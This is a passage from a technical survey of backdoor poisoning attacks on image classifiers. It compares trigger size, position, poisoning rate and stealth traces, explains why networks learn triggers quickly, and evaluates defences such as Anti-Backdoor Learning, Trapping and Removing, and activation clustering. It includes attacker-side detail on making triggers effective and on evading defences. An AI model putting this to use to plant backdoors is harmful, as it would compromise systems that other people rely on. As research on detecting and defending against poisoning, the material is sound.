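By 2023, published attacks differed in so many settings that they were hard to compare. Abad and colleagues therefore tested a plain square patch, varying the settings one at a time and in combination, and trained each configuration five times. They used four pretrained networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152), five positions, three colours and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. The patch measured 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height. The largest covered 0.64% of the area, or a square about 2.6 pixels a side on a CIFAR-10 image at its original size.

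Patch size affected the attack's success more than the poisoning rate did. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate, enlarging a black patch in the bottom right corner from 6% to 8% raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to more than 90%. Changing the poisoning rate made little difference with a large patch, though raising it could help a great deal with a small one.

The best position for the patch depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, patches smaller than 8% worked less well in the middle, where they compete with the object. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack worked reliably only in the middle, and Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because the objects there are often off-centre. The best colour depended on the background. A black patch in the corner of an MNIST image had little effect because the corner is already black, while a white one worked well. On Tiny ImageNet, green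 worked better than black or white.

Raising the poisoning rate generally strengthened the attack and lowered clean accuracy, though the drop in accuracy was less than one percentage point in nearly every case. The exception was ResNet-152 on Tiny ImageNet, whose clean accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.90% at the 2% rate.

The use of pretrained networks limits these findings and may partly explain the strong effect of patch size. The early layers were fixed, so the network could use a patch only if those layers already responded to it, and a patch that covers less than 1% of the image may barely change their output. On AlexNet, the success rate was close to zero when only the last layer was trained, and rose once Abad and colleagues trained all the fully connected layers. They concluded that backdoors are easier to plant when the whole network trains from scratch, as it does in most of the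 small-model experiments.

### Traces in the image, the representation and the parameters

Papers often call an attack "stealthy" because people can't see the trigger, or because one particular defence fails to detect it. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, define stealth as the difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a clean one under any relevant inspection. Nobody can measure that directly, since no set of tests covers every possible inspection. They measured the traces that a backdoor leaves in three places instead:

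- in the image, how much the trigger changes the pixels or the visible structure;
- in the representation, how far triggered images lie from clean ones;
- in the parameters, whether a few of the network's channels (the maps that individual filters produce) react strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on the output.

The study covers ten attacks, four datasets and three architectures: ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer. Besides the patch, the blended overlay and WaNet, it includes BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels, and Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which are designed to make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones by their representations. Narcissus and Grond keep the correct labels. DFST applies a style filter and requires control over training. DFBA modifies a trained model without using any poisoned images.

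The success rates below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the average size of each attack's traces on ResNet-18 across all four datasets, as a percentile among the attacks tested. A low number means a small trace.

| Attack | Success at 5% rate | Success at 0.3% rate | Image | Representation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 100% | 37 | 70 | 69 |
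| Blended overlay | 99.8% | 94.8% | 62 | 59 | 45 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 95.3% (at 2%) | 31 | 56 | 69 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 69.5% (at 2%) | 15 | 67 | 70 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 92.2% | 57 | 23 | 52 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 87.9% | 69 | 34 | 40 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 98.9% | 89 | 37 | 38 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 76.6% | 42 | 33 | 19 |
| DFST | 100% | 100% | 86 | 87 | 52 |
| DFBA | 100% (no poisoning) | – | 27 | 100 | 91 |

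A network trained with the BadNets patch on 150 images, 0.3% of the training set, had a clean accuracy of 94.7%, the same as a network trained without poison, and the attack succeeded every time. Earlier studies of such a patch reported success rates of 89.5% with 5% of the training set poisoned and 95.0% with 10%, so details of the set-up can matter more than the poisoning rate.

Several of the subtler attacks were weaker or less stable. Tajalli and colleagues used a 2% poisoning rate instead of 0.3% for WaNet and BppAttack because networks have difficulty learning these triggers from so few images. When they retrained the WaNet network at the 5% poisoning rate with different random seeds, the attack's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, while the success rates for BadNets, the blended overlay and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point. On the vision transformer, WaNet's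 success rate was 22.1% and BppAttack's was 3.5%. Adap-Patch did much worse with more poisoned images than with fewer.

None of the ten attacks left small traces in the image, the representation and the parameters at once. BppAttack changes the image least but leaves large traces in the representation and the parameters. Adap-Patch leaves the smallest traces in the representation, but its trigger is more noticeable. Grond, the most balanced attack, is still at the 42nd percentile for changes to the image. Tajalli and colleagues also calculated how similarly different measures rank the attacks, on a scale from $-1$ (opposite order) to $+1$ (same order). The score was $+0.66$ on average for two measures of the image, and $-0.24$ for a measure of the image and a measure of the parameters. The negative score suggests that attacks with less visible triggers tend to leave larger traces in the parameters.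 However, with only ten attacks, its 95% interval runs from $-0.41$ to $0.07$. The safer conclusion is that a small trace in one place does not predict a small trace in another, rather than that reducing one increases the other.

Different measures of the change to an image can also rank triggers differently. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the BadNets patch changes a single value by up to 0.81 and the blended overlay by at most 0.19. Summed over the whole image, the changes are 13 for the patch and 230 for the overlay. The results also depend on which images one measures, since some attackers, including Chen and colleagues, use a faint trigger in training and a strong one afterwards. The Narcissus trigger is about three times as strong in the test images as in the training images.

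A failed attack can seem stealthier than a successful one if stealth is judged only by the distance between the network's representations of triggered and clean images, because a network that has not learned the trigger processes both much the same way. On Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, BppAttack had a success rate of 73.6% at a 5% poisoning rate, and the distance was 1.34. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, the distance was only 0.04, but the success rate was 1%.

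To check whether failed attacks explained their results, Tajalli and colleagues removed every case with a success rate below 80%. The same attacks still had the smallest traces in the representation and in the parameters, but Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one case left. They then retrained those two cases 14 times each, with different seeds and target labels. On two of the three representation measures, every Adap-Patch run had smaller traces than any of 28 networks with BadNets, blended, WaNet or BppAttack backdoors. The same was true of Grond on two of the three parameter measures. On the third measure in each set, their values overlapped with those of the other attacks.

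## Why networks learn triggers quickly, and defences that act during training

Networks often learn a trigger within the first few passes through the training data, even when it appears on only one training image in a hundred. This happens well before they classify ordinary images accurately. One defence uses this by picking out the images that the network learns unusually early. Another gives the network a small side branch, which learns the trigger first, and deletes the branch after training.

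### How the training steps add up

In the CIFAR-10 example, 500 of the 50,000 training images carry a stamp and the wrong label "airplane". A batch of 128 images contains 1.28 of them on average. Let $W_t$ be the final layer's weights for the class "airplane" and $a$ the representation of an image. With the usual loss, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_t}=\begin{cases}(p_t-1)\,a & \text{if the label is airplane,}\\ p_t\,a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

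Training moves the weights against the gradient, so it adds a multiple of $a$ to $W_t$ for every image labelled "airplane" and subtracts a multiple of $a$ for every other image.

Suppose the representation of a stamped frog is $c+d$, where $c$ comes from the frog and $d$ from the stamp. Each stamped frog adds some of $c$ and some of $d$ to $W_t$. But about 4,940 frogs still have their correct label, and they subtract vectors much like $c$. No image subtracts $d$, because the stamp appears only with the label "airplane". The stamp's contributions also all point in the same direction. Five hundred vectors of length 1 add up to length 500 if they share a direction, but to only about 22 if their directions are random. Contributions from intended features fall in between, since airplanes have wings in common but differ in angle, colour and background.

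The same process strengthens the filters in earlier layers that respond to the stamp. Real triggers do not add exactly the same vector to every representation, so this account fits a fixed patch better than a trigger that varies with the image.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared how fast the training loss falls on poisoned and clean images. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a small residual network, WideResNet-16-1. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster for more successful attacks and at higher poisoning rates.

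A 10% rate makes the trigger unusually common, but rare triggers work too. At a 0.5% rate, four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tried succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

### Simplicity bias

A network learns one general rule about the stamp instead of memorising 500 mislabelled images one by one, and repetition alone does not explain this. Part of the reason is probably simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. When several features predict the label, a network with this bias relies on the simplest.

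Testing this requires a way to compare how simple features are. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets in which any one of several features was enough to separate two classes. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to separate the classes using only that feature. In one dataset, a single straight cut separated the classes along the simplest feature, while the classes alternated in five bands along each of the others.

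They then trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and scrambled some of the features in the test data. With the simple feature scrambled, the networks scored 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. With all the complex features scrambled and the simple one intact, they still scored 1.0, which is perfect separation. Adding more complex features did not change the result.

By this measure a fixed patch is very simple, because a weighted sum of its pixels and a threshold can detect it. Detecting the shape of a frog takes far more pieces, though nobody can count them exactly for natural photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature and therefore relied on partly artificial datasets.

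One such dataset consists of collages that join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training images, both halves predict the label. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trained fully connected networks on these collages and tested them on two further sets. Only the digit predicted the label in one set, and only the photograph did in the other, with the remaining half taken from a random class. The standard network used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing when only the photograph predicted the label.

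That network used ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero. Teney and colleagues replaced it with functions learned for the task, each made of straight segments joining about 50 points. In an inner loop they trained a network with the current function, and in an outer loop they adjusted the function to improve accuracy on separate validation images. When only the photograph or only the digit predicted the label in the validation images, the resulting function made the network rely more on that feature.

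The shift was incomplete. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs with no competing digit, and after enough training the network again relied mainly on the digit. The method also requires validation images in which the unwanted feature does not predict the label, and a defender cannot make these without knowing the trigger. On ordinary image classification, the learned activation functions gave very little benefit over ReLU, so the bias that helps the attacker also suits that task.

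The collages resemble clean-label poisoning, where the trigger competes with intended features that also predict the label. The trigger in BadNets doesn't compete with them in this way, because the shape of a relabelled frog doesn't predict its new label.

### How strong a rare trigger must be

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out how a trigger's strength can make up for its rarity. Their model replaces images with points from two Gaussian clouds, one centred at $\mu$ and labelled $+1$, the other centred at $-\mu$ and labelled $-1$. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the $+1$ cloud, moves those points a distance $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, and relabels them $-1$.

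The share $\pi$ is the poison fraction, and the distance $\alpha$ is the trigger strength. The blend ratio of an overlay is also written $\alpha$, but it is a different quantity. The poison fraction is measured within the class that the attacker draws from. Since the two classes are equally large, the poisoning rate over the whole training set is $\pi/2$.

The network is a single neuron with a quadratic term,

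$$f(x)=w^\top x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2+c,$$

and the sign of $f$ gives the predicted label. Training minimises the squared difference between $f$ and the label. In the version with fixed features, $\beta=0$ and the neuron is a linear classifier. In the version with learned features, $u$ points along the trigger, with a correction for the shape of the noise, and training chooses $\beta$. For the outline below, let the noise have size 1 in every direction and let $v$ be at right angles to $\mu$, so that a clean classifier ignores the trigger.

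With fixed features, the neuron can use only the average shift that the poisoned points cause. Training gives it a weight along $v$ that is proportional to how many points moved and how far they moved, so $w_v\propto-\pi\alpha$. A triggered test point lies $\alpha$ further along $v$, which changes its score by

$$w_v\,\alpha\;\propto\;-\pi\alpha^2.$$

With learned features, the neuron also has the squared feature $(u^\top x)^2$, which is about $\alpha^2$ for a poisoned point. By the same reasoning, training sets $\beta\propto-\pi\alpha^2$. The quadratic term then changes the score of a triggered point by

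$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\alpha^2\;\propto\;-\pi\alpha^4.$$

To reach a given success rate, the attacker needs a given change in the score. As $\pi$ becomes small, $\pi\alpha^2$ must therefore stay constant in the first case and $\pi\alpha^4$ in the second, which gives

$$\alpha_{\text{fixed}}\propto\pi^{-1/2},\qquad \alpha_{\text{learned}}\propto\pi^{-1/4}.$$

If an attacker can poison only a hundredth as many images, the trigger must be $100^{1/2}=10$ times stronger with fixed features, but only $100^{1/4}\approx3.2$ times stronger with learned features. Doubling the strength makes up for having a quarter as many poisoned images with fixed features, and a sixteenth as many with learned features. Abad and colleagues' finding that patch size mattered more than the poisoning rate is consistent with this, although patch size is not quite the same as strength in this model.

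In both versions the backdoor changes clean accuracy only in proportion to $\pi^2$, which is tiny for a rare trigger. Noise keeps some triggered points on the original side however strong the trigger is, so the success rate has a ceiling below 100%. If the clean classifier is right 93.3% of the time, the ceiling for small $\pi$ is about 98.5%.

Seddik and Seddik tested the neuron on artificial data and on pairs of classes from three image datasets. The table gives the results at a poison fraction of 0.01 for the artificial data, MNIST (3 against 8) and CIFAR-10 (ship against bird).

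| Data | Features | Clean accuracy | Success at strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | learned | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Artificial | fixed | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| MNIST | learned | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | fixed | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | learned | 0.71–0.72 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | fixed | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

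The contrast is most striking on MNIST at strength 1, where the attack succeeds on 0.97 of triggered points with learned features and 0.15 with fixed ones. But with only two classes, every ordinary mistake on the attacked class counts as a success. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.85 makes such mistakes about 15% of the time, so the attack on the fixed features probably had no effect. The two versions also differ by 0.12 in clean accuracy, whereas the theory predicts almost no difference. The artificial data give a fairer comparison, and on them the attack works better with learned features only when the trigger is stronger.

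The image experiments are less realistic than they sound because Seddik and Seddik trained on synthetic points instead of real images. They estimated the mean and covariance of each dataset and drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those values. Their trigger was the direction in which the data vary most, which is a pattern spread over the whole image rather than a patch in one corner. The theory also fixes $u$ in advance. When they trained $u$ too, its overlap with the trigger direction was 0.95 for a weaker trigger and 0.64 for a stronger one, where 1 is a perfect match.

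They also trained a multi-neuron network, once in a regime where its features hardly change and once in a regime where they do. In the second regime, a weaker trigger was enough at every poison fraction they tried. So the advantage of learned features extends beyond one neuron, though the exact exponents may not carry over.

### Spare capacity

A backdoor also requires a network that can hold one more rule without giving up any it needs. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, made this precise for two-class problems. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that training can produce and $h^*$ the correct one. The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which there are separate sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some $h\in\mathcal H$ satisfies

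$$h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all }x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. In words, the classifier can label the extra sets in any way at all and still be right on ordinary data. Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor is possible if the capacity, counted over the sets of inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, is at least 1, and impossible if it is 0. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once.

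Linear classifiers show both cases. If images have $d$ pixels but ordinary images vary in only $s$ directions, at least $d-s$ directions are free, and a weight along one of them never affects how an ordinary image is classified. The corner pixel in BadNets is an example, since it is dark in every ordinary digit. The attacker need not know which directions are free, because with enough of them a random pattern works with high probability. If ordinary inputs instead fill a solid region of space, any change to a linear boundary through that region mislabels some of them, and the capacity is 0.

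In this theory, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of $\mathcal H$ and the success rate the attacker wants. It does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. But in Seddik and Seddik's model, the fraction of poisoned examples matters. The results differ because Manoj and Blum assume a learner that fits every training example, whereas the quadratic neuron minimises an average error and can leave rare examples misclassified. Networks that train until the loss is almost zero are probably closer to Manoj and Blum's assumption.

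### Limiting the network's flexibility

If a backdoor needs spare capacity, a defender could try to leave none. The usual tool is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights or otherwise restricts how complicated a function the model can learn. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured its effect by letting the poisoned data count gradually. For a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 they found the model parameters

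$$w^*(q)=\arg\min_w\; L(D,w)+q\,L(P,w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ the poisoned images, $\Omega$ the penalty and $\lambda$ its strength. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, measured against the attacker's label, as $q$ rises from 0 to 1. A steep fall near $q=0$ means that the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned images hardly count. Cinà and colleagues summarised each curve by its slope at $q=0$, rescaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$, with values near 1 for the fastest learning.

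Most of their tests used simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, on pairs of classes with 1,500 training images. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, these classifiers worked on features from a pretrained network. Stronger regularisation flattened the curves, while more poisoned images and larger or more visible triggers made them steeper. With suitable settings, the classifiers were accurate on clean images and mostly ignored the trigger. Fewer settings achieved this when the patch was twice as wide and twice as high.

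The results for deep networks are less encouraging. Cinà and colleagues varied how long they trained these networks, reasoning that shorter training yields a simpler function. With 5% of Imagenette poisoned, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned for 10 epochs had a clean accuracy of 95.9% and gave the attacker's label to 41.6% of triggered images. After 50 epochs the figures were 97.4% and 52.6%. With 15% poisoned, the network gave the attacker's label to 88.0% of triggered images after 10 epochs and 88.9% after 50. Stopping early therefore weakened the backdoor only somewhat with 5% poisoned and hardly at all with 15%. The rescaled slope was above 0.9 for every deep network, so it barely distinguished them.

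Limiting a model's flexibility can also help a defender detect poisoning, because a model that cannot fit the poisoned images has an unusually high training loss. Manoj and Blum tested this on MNIST with adversarial training, which trains a network to give the right label even after small changes to the image. The training loss rose with the share of poisoned images, and the networks that reached a low loss were robust to the trigger. Their proof that the method works assumes the defender knows which kinds of change the attacker may use.

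### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues' defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning, uses the speed at which the loss falls and does not change the network's flexibility. It needs neither clean images nor knowledge of the trigger, but the defender must control training. In their experiments, training lasted 100 epochs.

During the first 20 epochs, the defence changes the loss. If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on an image and $\gamma$ a threshold, training minimises the average over the whole training set $D$ of

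$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell,\qquad \gamma=0.5.$$

While $\ell$ is above 0.5, training is ordinary. Once $\ell$ drops below 0.5, meaning the network gives the attached label a probability above 61%, the sign flips and training pushes the loss up again. This keeps the loss on clean images near 0.5. The network learns poisoned images so quickly that the loss on many of them still falls well below that. At epoch 20 the defence sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss as a suspect set $D_b$ and keeps the rest as $D_c$.

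For the other 80 epochs, training minimises

$$\mathbb E_{D_c}[\ell]-\mathbb E_{D_b}[\ell].$$

The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the labels attached to the suspect images. On CIFAR-10 the suspect set holds 500 images, so at a 10% poisoning rate at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in $D_c$ with the target label. The defence can still work because all the poisoned images depend on the same link between trigger and label, so breaking that link for the suspect images affects the others.

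Deleting low-loss images after about five epochs did not work. Some poisoned images still had a high loss at that point, and two of the attacks could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images left. By epoch 20 of ordinary training, many clean images had a low loss too. In a test with BadNets, Li and colleagues deleted a suspect set of 20% of the data and retrained from scratch. The attack still succeeded 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% under the full defence.

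In tests against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% and raised the average clean accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8%. It reduced the success rate of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack to 0% and brought three others below 0.1%, including Barni and colleagues' stripes. Success rates were still 16.2% for the blended overlay, 18.5% for Dynamic, whose trigger changes from image to image, and 29.8% for a composite attack. With half of the training set poisoned, the BadNets success rate was still only 5.0%. With 70% poisoned, the overlay's success rate was 62.3% and Dynamic's was 69.4%.

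These comparisons make the defence look slightly better than it is. Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without data augmentation (random crops, flips and blanked-out squares) because augmentation weakens backdoors, but they used it for all the defences. Augmentation may explain the defended networks' higher clean accuracy and some of the fall in the success rate. It cannot explain most of that fall, since another defence with the same augmentation left the BadNets success rate at 99.98%.

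### Trapping and Removing

Trapping and Removing, the defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, gives the trigger an easier path through the network instead of identifying suspect images, as Anti-Backdoor Learning must. A small side branch runs from the input to the final layer, in parallel with the main network. For a ResNet-18, the branch has three convolutional blocks, one for each time the main network halves the size of its feature maps. Each block learns an attention map that strengthens the response at some positions in the image and weakens it at others.

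In a preliminary test with equally weighted branches, the side branch had a higher attack success rate after five epochs of ordinary training, while the main branch had higher clean accuracy. The loss gradients at the branches' outputs show this split more directly. They were about equally large at the start, but within six epochs the side branch's gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times the main branch's for BadNets and more than 1,000 times for the stripes. On clean images, the ratio stayed near 1. If ordinary training continues, the main branch also learns the trigger.

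The defence therefore adds terms to the loss that keep the branches apart. Write $S_o$ and $S_h$ for the representations in the main and side branches, and $P_o$ and $P_h$ for their predicted probabilities. The combined prediction is

$$P=w_oP_o+w_hP_h,\qquad w_o=\frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)},\qquad w_h=1-w_o,$$

where $E$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The less certain branch gets the larger weight. If the side branch learns some easy clean images early and becomes certain of them, the main branch thus still gets the chance to learn them.

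After a first epoch with only the classification loss $L_c$, training minimises

$$L=L_c+L_{\text{rep}}+\kappa L_{\text{pred}}+L_{\text{cross}}+L_{\text{keep}}.$$

With $\cos$ for cosine similarity, and $c_o^y$ and $c_h^y$ for each branch's average representation of images labelled $y$ in the previous epoch, the extra terms are averages over the training set:

- $L_{\text{rep}}=\mathbb E[\cos(S_o,S_h)]$ pushes the two representations of an image apart;
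- $L_{\text{pred}}=-\mathbb E[\lVert P_o-P_h\rVert_2]$ pushes the two predictions apart;
- $L_{\text{cross}}=\mathbb E[\cos(S_o,c_h^y)+\cos(S_h,c_o^y)]$ keeps each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch;
- $L_{\text{keep}}=-\mathbb E[\cos(S_h,c_h^y)]$ keeps the side branch close to what it has already learned.

The weight $\kappa$ is 1 for CIFAR-10. After 200 epochs the defender deletes the side branch and keeps the main network. The average success rate of five attacks was 0.5% with all four extra terms and between 30% and 89% when any one of them was missing.

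The main experiments covered ten attacks, six with changed labels and four without, mostly at a 10% poisoning rate. The next table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all from the study that introduced Trapping and Removing. Each entry in the last two columns gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy.

| Attack | Success without defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Trapping and Removing |
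|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.7% / 90.5% | 0.0% / 94.1% |
| Blended overlay | 99.8% | 7.0% / 90.2% | 0.0% / 94.1% |
| WaNet | 95.8% | 19.9% / 80.8% | 1.9% / 92.8% |
| Dynamic | 95.2% | 94.2% / 83.1% | 0.8% / 93.4% |
| Stripes (clean-label) | 64.8% | 5.6% / 92.3% | 0.0% / 94.7% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 99.4% | 41.7% / 72.5% | 0.3% / 93.5% |
| Average of all ten | 94.5% | 28.2% / 83.7% | 0.4% / 93.4% |

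The average clean accuracy was 94.5% without a defence, so Trapping and Removing lowered it by about one percentage point. Training a WideResNet-16-1 took 1,332 seconds with the defence and 1,052 without it.

The main network can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify the object under the trigger, because the rate counts only predictions of the target label. The extra terms reward the main network for disagreeing with the side branch, and any label other than the target satisfies them. For one poisoned training image, the side branch was almost certain of the target label, while the main network was almost certain of another wrong label.

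### Triggers that networks learn slowly

Both defences assume that networks learn triggers early, but the results in Anti-Backdoor Learning only partly support the expectation that a slow trigger would defeat them. The three triggers that took more than two epochs to learn, Barni and colleagues' stripes and two attacks that work on the network's representations, all ended with success rates below 0.1%. The blended overlay and Dynamic attacks partly survived, although the network learned them within two epochs. Li and colleagues suspect that an overlay is harder to isolate because it mixes with the background and looks like a natural pattern. Whether the network learns a trigger clearly earlier than the clean images may matter more than how early it learns the trigger.

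Trapping and Removing is more sensitive to triggers that networks learn slowly. The side branch takes longer to learn the WaNet and Dynamic triggers, partly because both attacks also put triggers on some images that keep their correct labels. On a WideResNet-16-1, the standard two-block branch reduced the attack success rate to 1.3% for WaNet and 1.1% for Dynamic. The rates were 81.7% and 86.3% with one block, and 80.4% and 65.2% with three. Removing the attention maps from the standard branch gave 81.4% and 88.1%. A branch that is too small does not learn the trigger reliably. If the branch is too large, its predictions become so confident that the entropy rule gives most of the weight to the main branch, which then learns the trigger.

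For BadNets, the success rate was 0% with all of these branches, so a defender could tune the branch on a simple patch and still have no protection against a warp. Matching the number of blocks to the main network worked in the reported tests, but a defender facing an unknown trigger cannot measure the success rate to check that this rule works.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to slow the learning of the trigger. In one test, the attacker trained a network and adjusted each poisoned image, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, to keep that network uncertain about it. The attack succeeded on 99.99% of triggered images without the defence and on none with it. Against the defence, adjusting the images to mislead the side branch succeeded 0.01% of the time, and making their representations resemble those of clean images succeeded 1.9% of the time. The adjustments seem to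 have depended on the network the attacker trained, and to have lost their effect when the defender started from new random weights. These tests do not rule out that an attacker could succeed by optimising one slow-to-learn trigger over many networks.

### Ordinary images that networks learn early

Networks also learn some clean images quickly. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, argue that networks prioritise simple examples even when the groups in the data are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut. A network then performs better on groups that are simple for it to learn than on groups that are complex. A defence that treats images learned early as suspicious could therefore act against whole groups of easy, clean images.

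With Anti-Backdoor Learning, this risk is greatest when nobody has poisoned the data, because the defence still sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains the network to get them wrong. Li and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 89.1% to 88.4%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also using a WideResNet-16-1, reported a fall from 91.2% to 70.4%. Neither study explains the gap, but its size suggests that the defence depends heavily on the details of training. Trapping and Removing lowered accuracy on the same clean data only to 90.4%.

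Its side branch still takes in some easy clean images, especially when the trigger is rare. For BadNets and the blended overlay, clean accuracy was lower with 1% of the training set poisoned than at higher poisoning rates, because the trigger stood out less from easy clean images.

The loss in accuracy can also be concentrated in one class, which an average doesn't show. On poisoned CIFAR-10, most classes lost less than two percentage points of accuracy compared with a network trained on clean data, and one class gained two points. But accuracy on airplanes, the target class, fell from 90.8% to 84.4%. This is probably because clean airplanes share their label with the poisoned images, and the loss terms push the main branch away from whatever the side branch associates with that label.

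## Finding poisoned images by their internal representations

Anti-Backdoor Learning acts during training, as does Trapping and Removing. A defender who holds the training data can instead train a network normally, let it learn the backdoor, and use it to find the poisoned images. The defender records the network's representation of every training image, looks for a group within one class whose representations differ from the rest, deletes that group, and trains a new network from scratch. The defender never deploys the first network, so its backdoor does no harm.

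In the CIFAR-10 example, 5,500 training images have the label "airplane". The network recognises 5,000 of them by features such as wings and the other 500 by the stamp. Write $h(x)$ for the representation of image $x$, and collect the representations of each class $c$ in

$$H_c=\{h(x_i) : y_i=c\}.$$

The premise is that $H_t$, for the target class $t$, forms two separate clusters, one of poisoned images and one of clean images, while $H_c$, for every other class $c$, forms a single cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022).

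There are two possible reasons why poisoned images have different internal representations from clean images with the same label. The trigger has to outweigh everything in the image that points to the original class, so the network may learn a very strong signal for it. The network may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut to the label "airplane", in which case nothing in training pushes poisoned images and real airplanes towards the same representation. A frog relabelled as an airplane also keeps some of its frog features. In clean-label poisoning, the images already match their labels, so the difference depends more on the trigger itself.

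### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned the premise into an algorithm that needs no trusted data. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who introduced blended triggers.) The defender

1. trains a network on the untrusted data;
2. runs every training image through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer;
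3. sorts these activations by class;
4. reduces each image's activations to ten numbers $z_i$ with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of each other;
5. splits each class into two clusters with two-means clustering.

The fourth step is there because distances between points become less informative when each point has hundreds of coordinates. Two-means clustering looks for two centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ that minimise

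$$\sum_i \min\big(\lVert z_i-m_1\rVert^2,\ \lVert z_i-m_2\rVert^2\big),$$

and each image joins the cluster with the nearer centre.

The clustering step always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether either is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three rules. The fastest uses cluster size. For example, if the attacker can have poisoned at most 20% of a class, a cluster with less than 20% of the images is suspicious. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. For an image with average distance $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the other one, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the defender averages it over the class. If the average is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, the class is suspicious, and the defender presumes that the smaller cluster is poisoned.

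Exclusionary reclassification, the rule that requires the most computation, trains a new network without the cluster and then uses that network to classify the cluster's images. Let $l$ be the number of images that receive their attached label and $p$ the number that receive the most common other label. If $l/p$ is below 1, the cluster counts as poisoned, and the most common other label indicates the class most of its images came from.

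On MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the network's internal representations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6%. Accuracy was still 99.9% when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single, more varied class and poisoned it with stamped 4s, 5s and 6s. The representations of the poisoned images lay close to those of ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another, probably because the network was not trained to tell them apart.

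The rules for choosing a cluster were less reliable than the clustering itself. A class of warning signs with 30% of its images poisoned split into clusters of 29% and 71%, but the clean 4s split into 30% and 70%, so size alone could not distinguish them. The warning signs also had the same silhouette score, 0.09, with and without poison. But exclusionary reclassification separated every case. On the image datasets, $l/p$ was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

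### Spectral signatures

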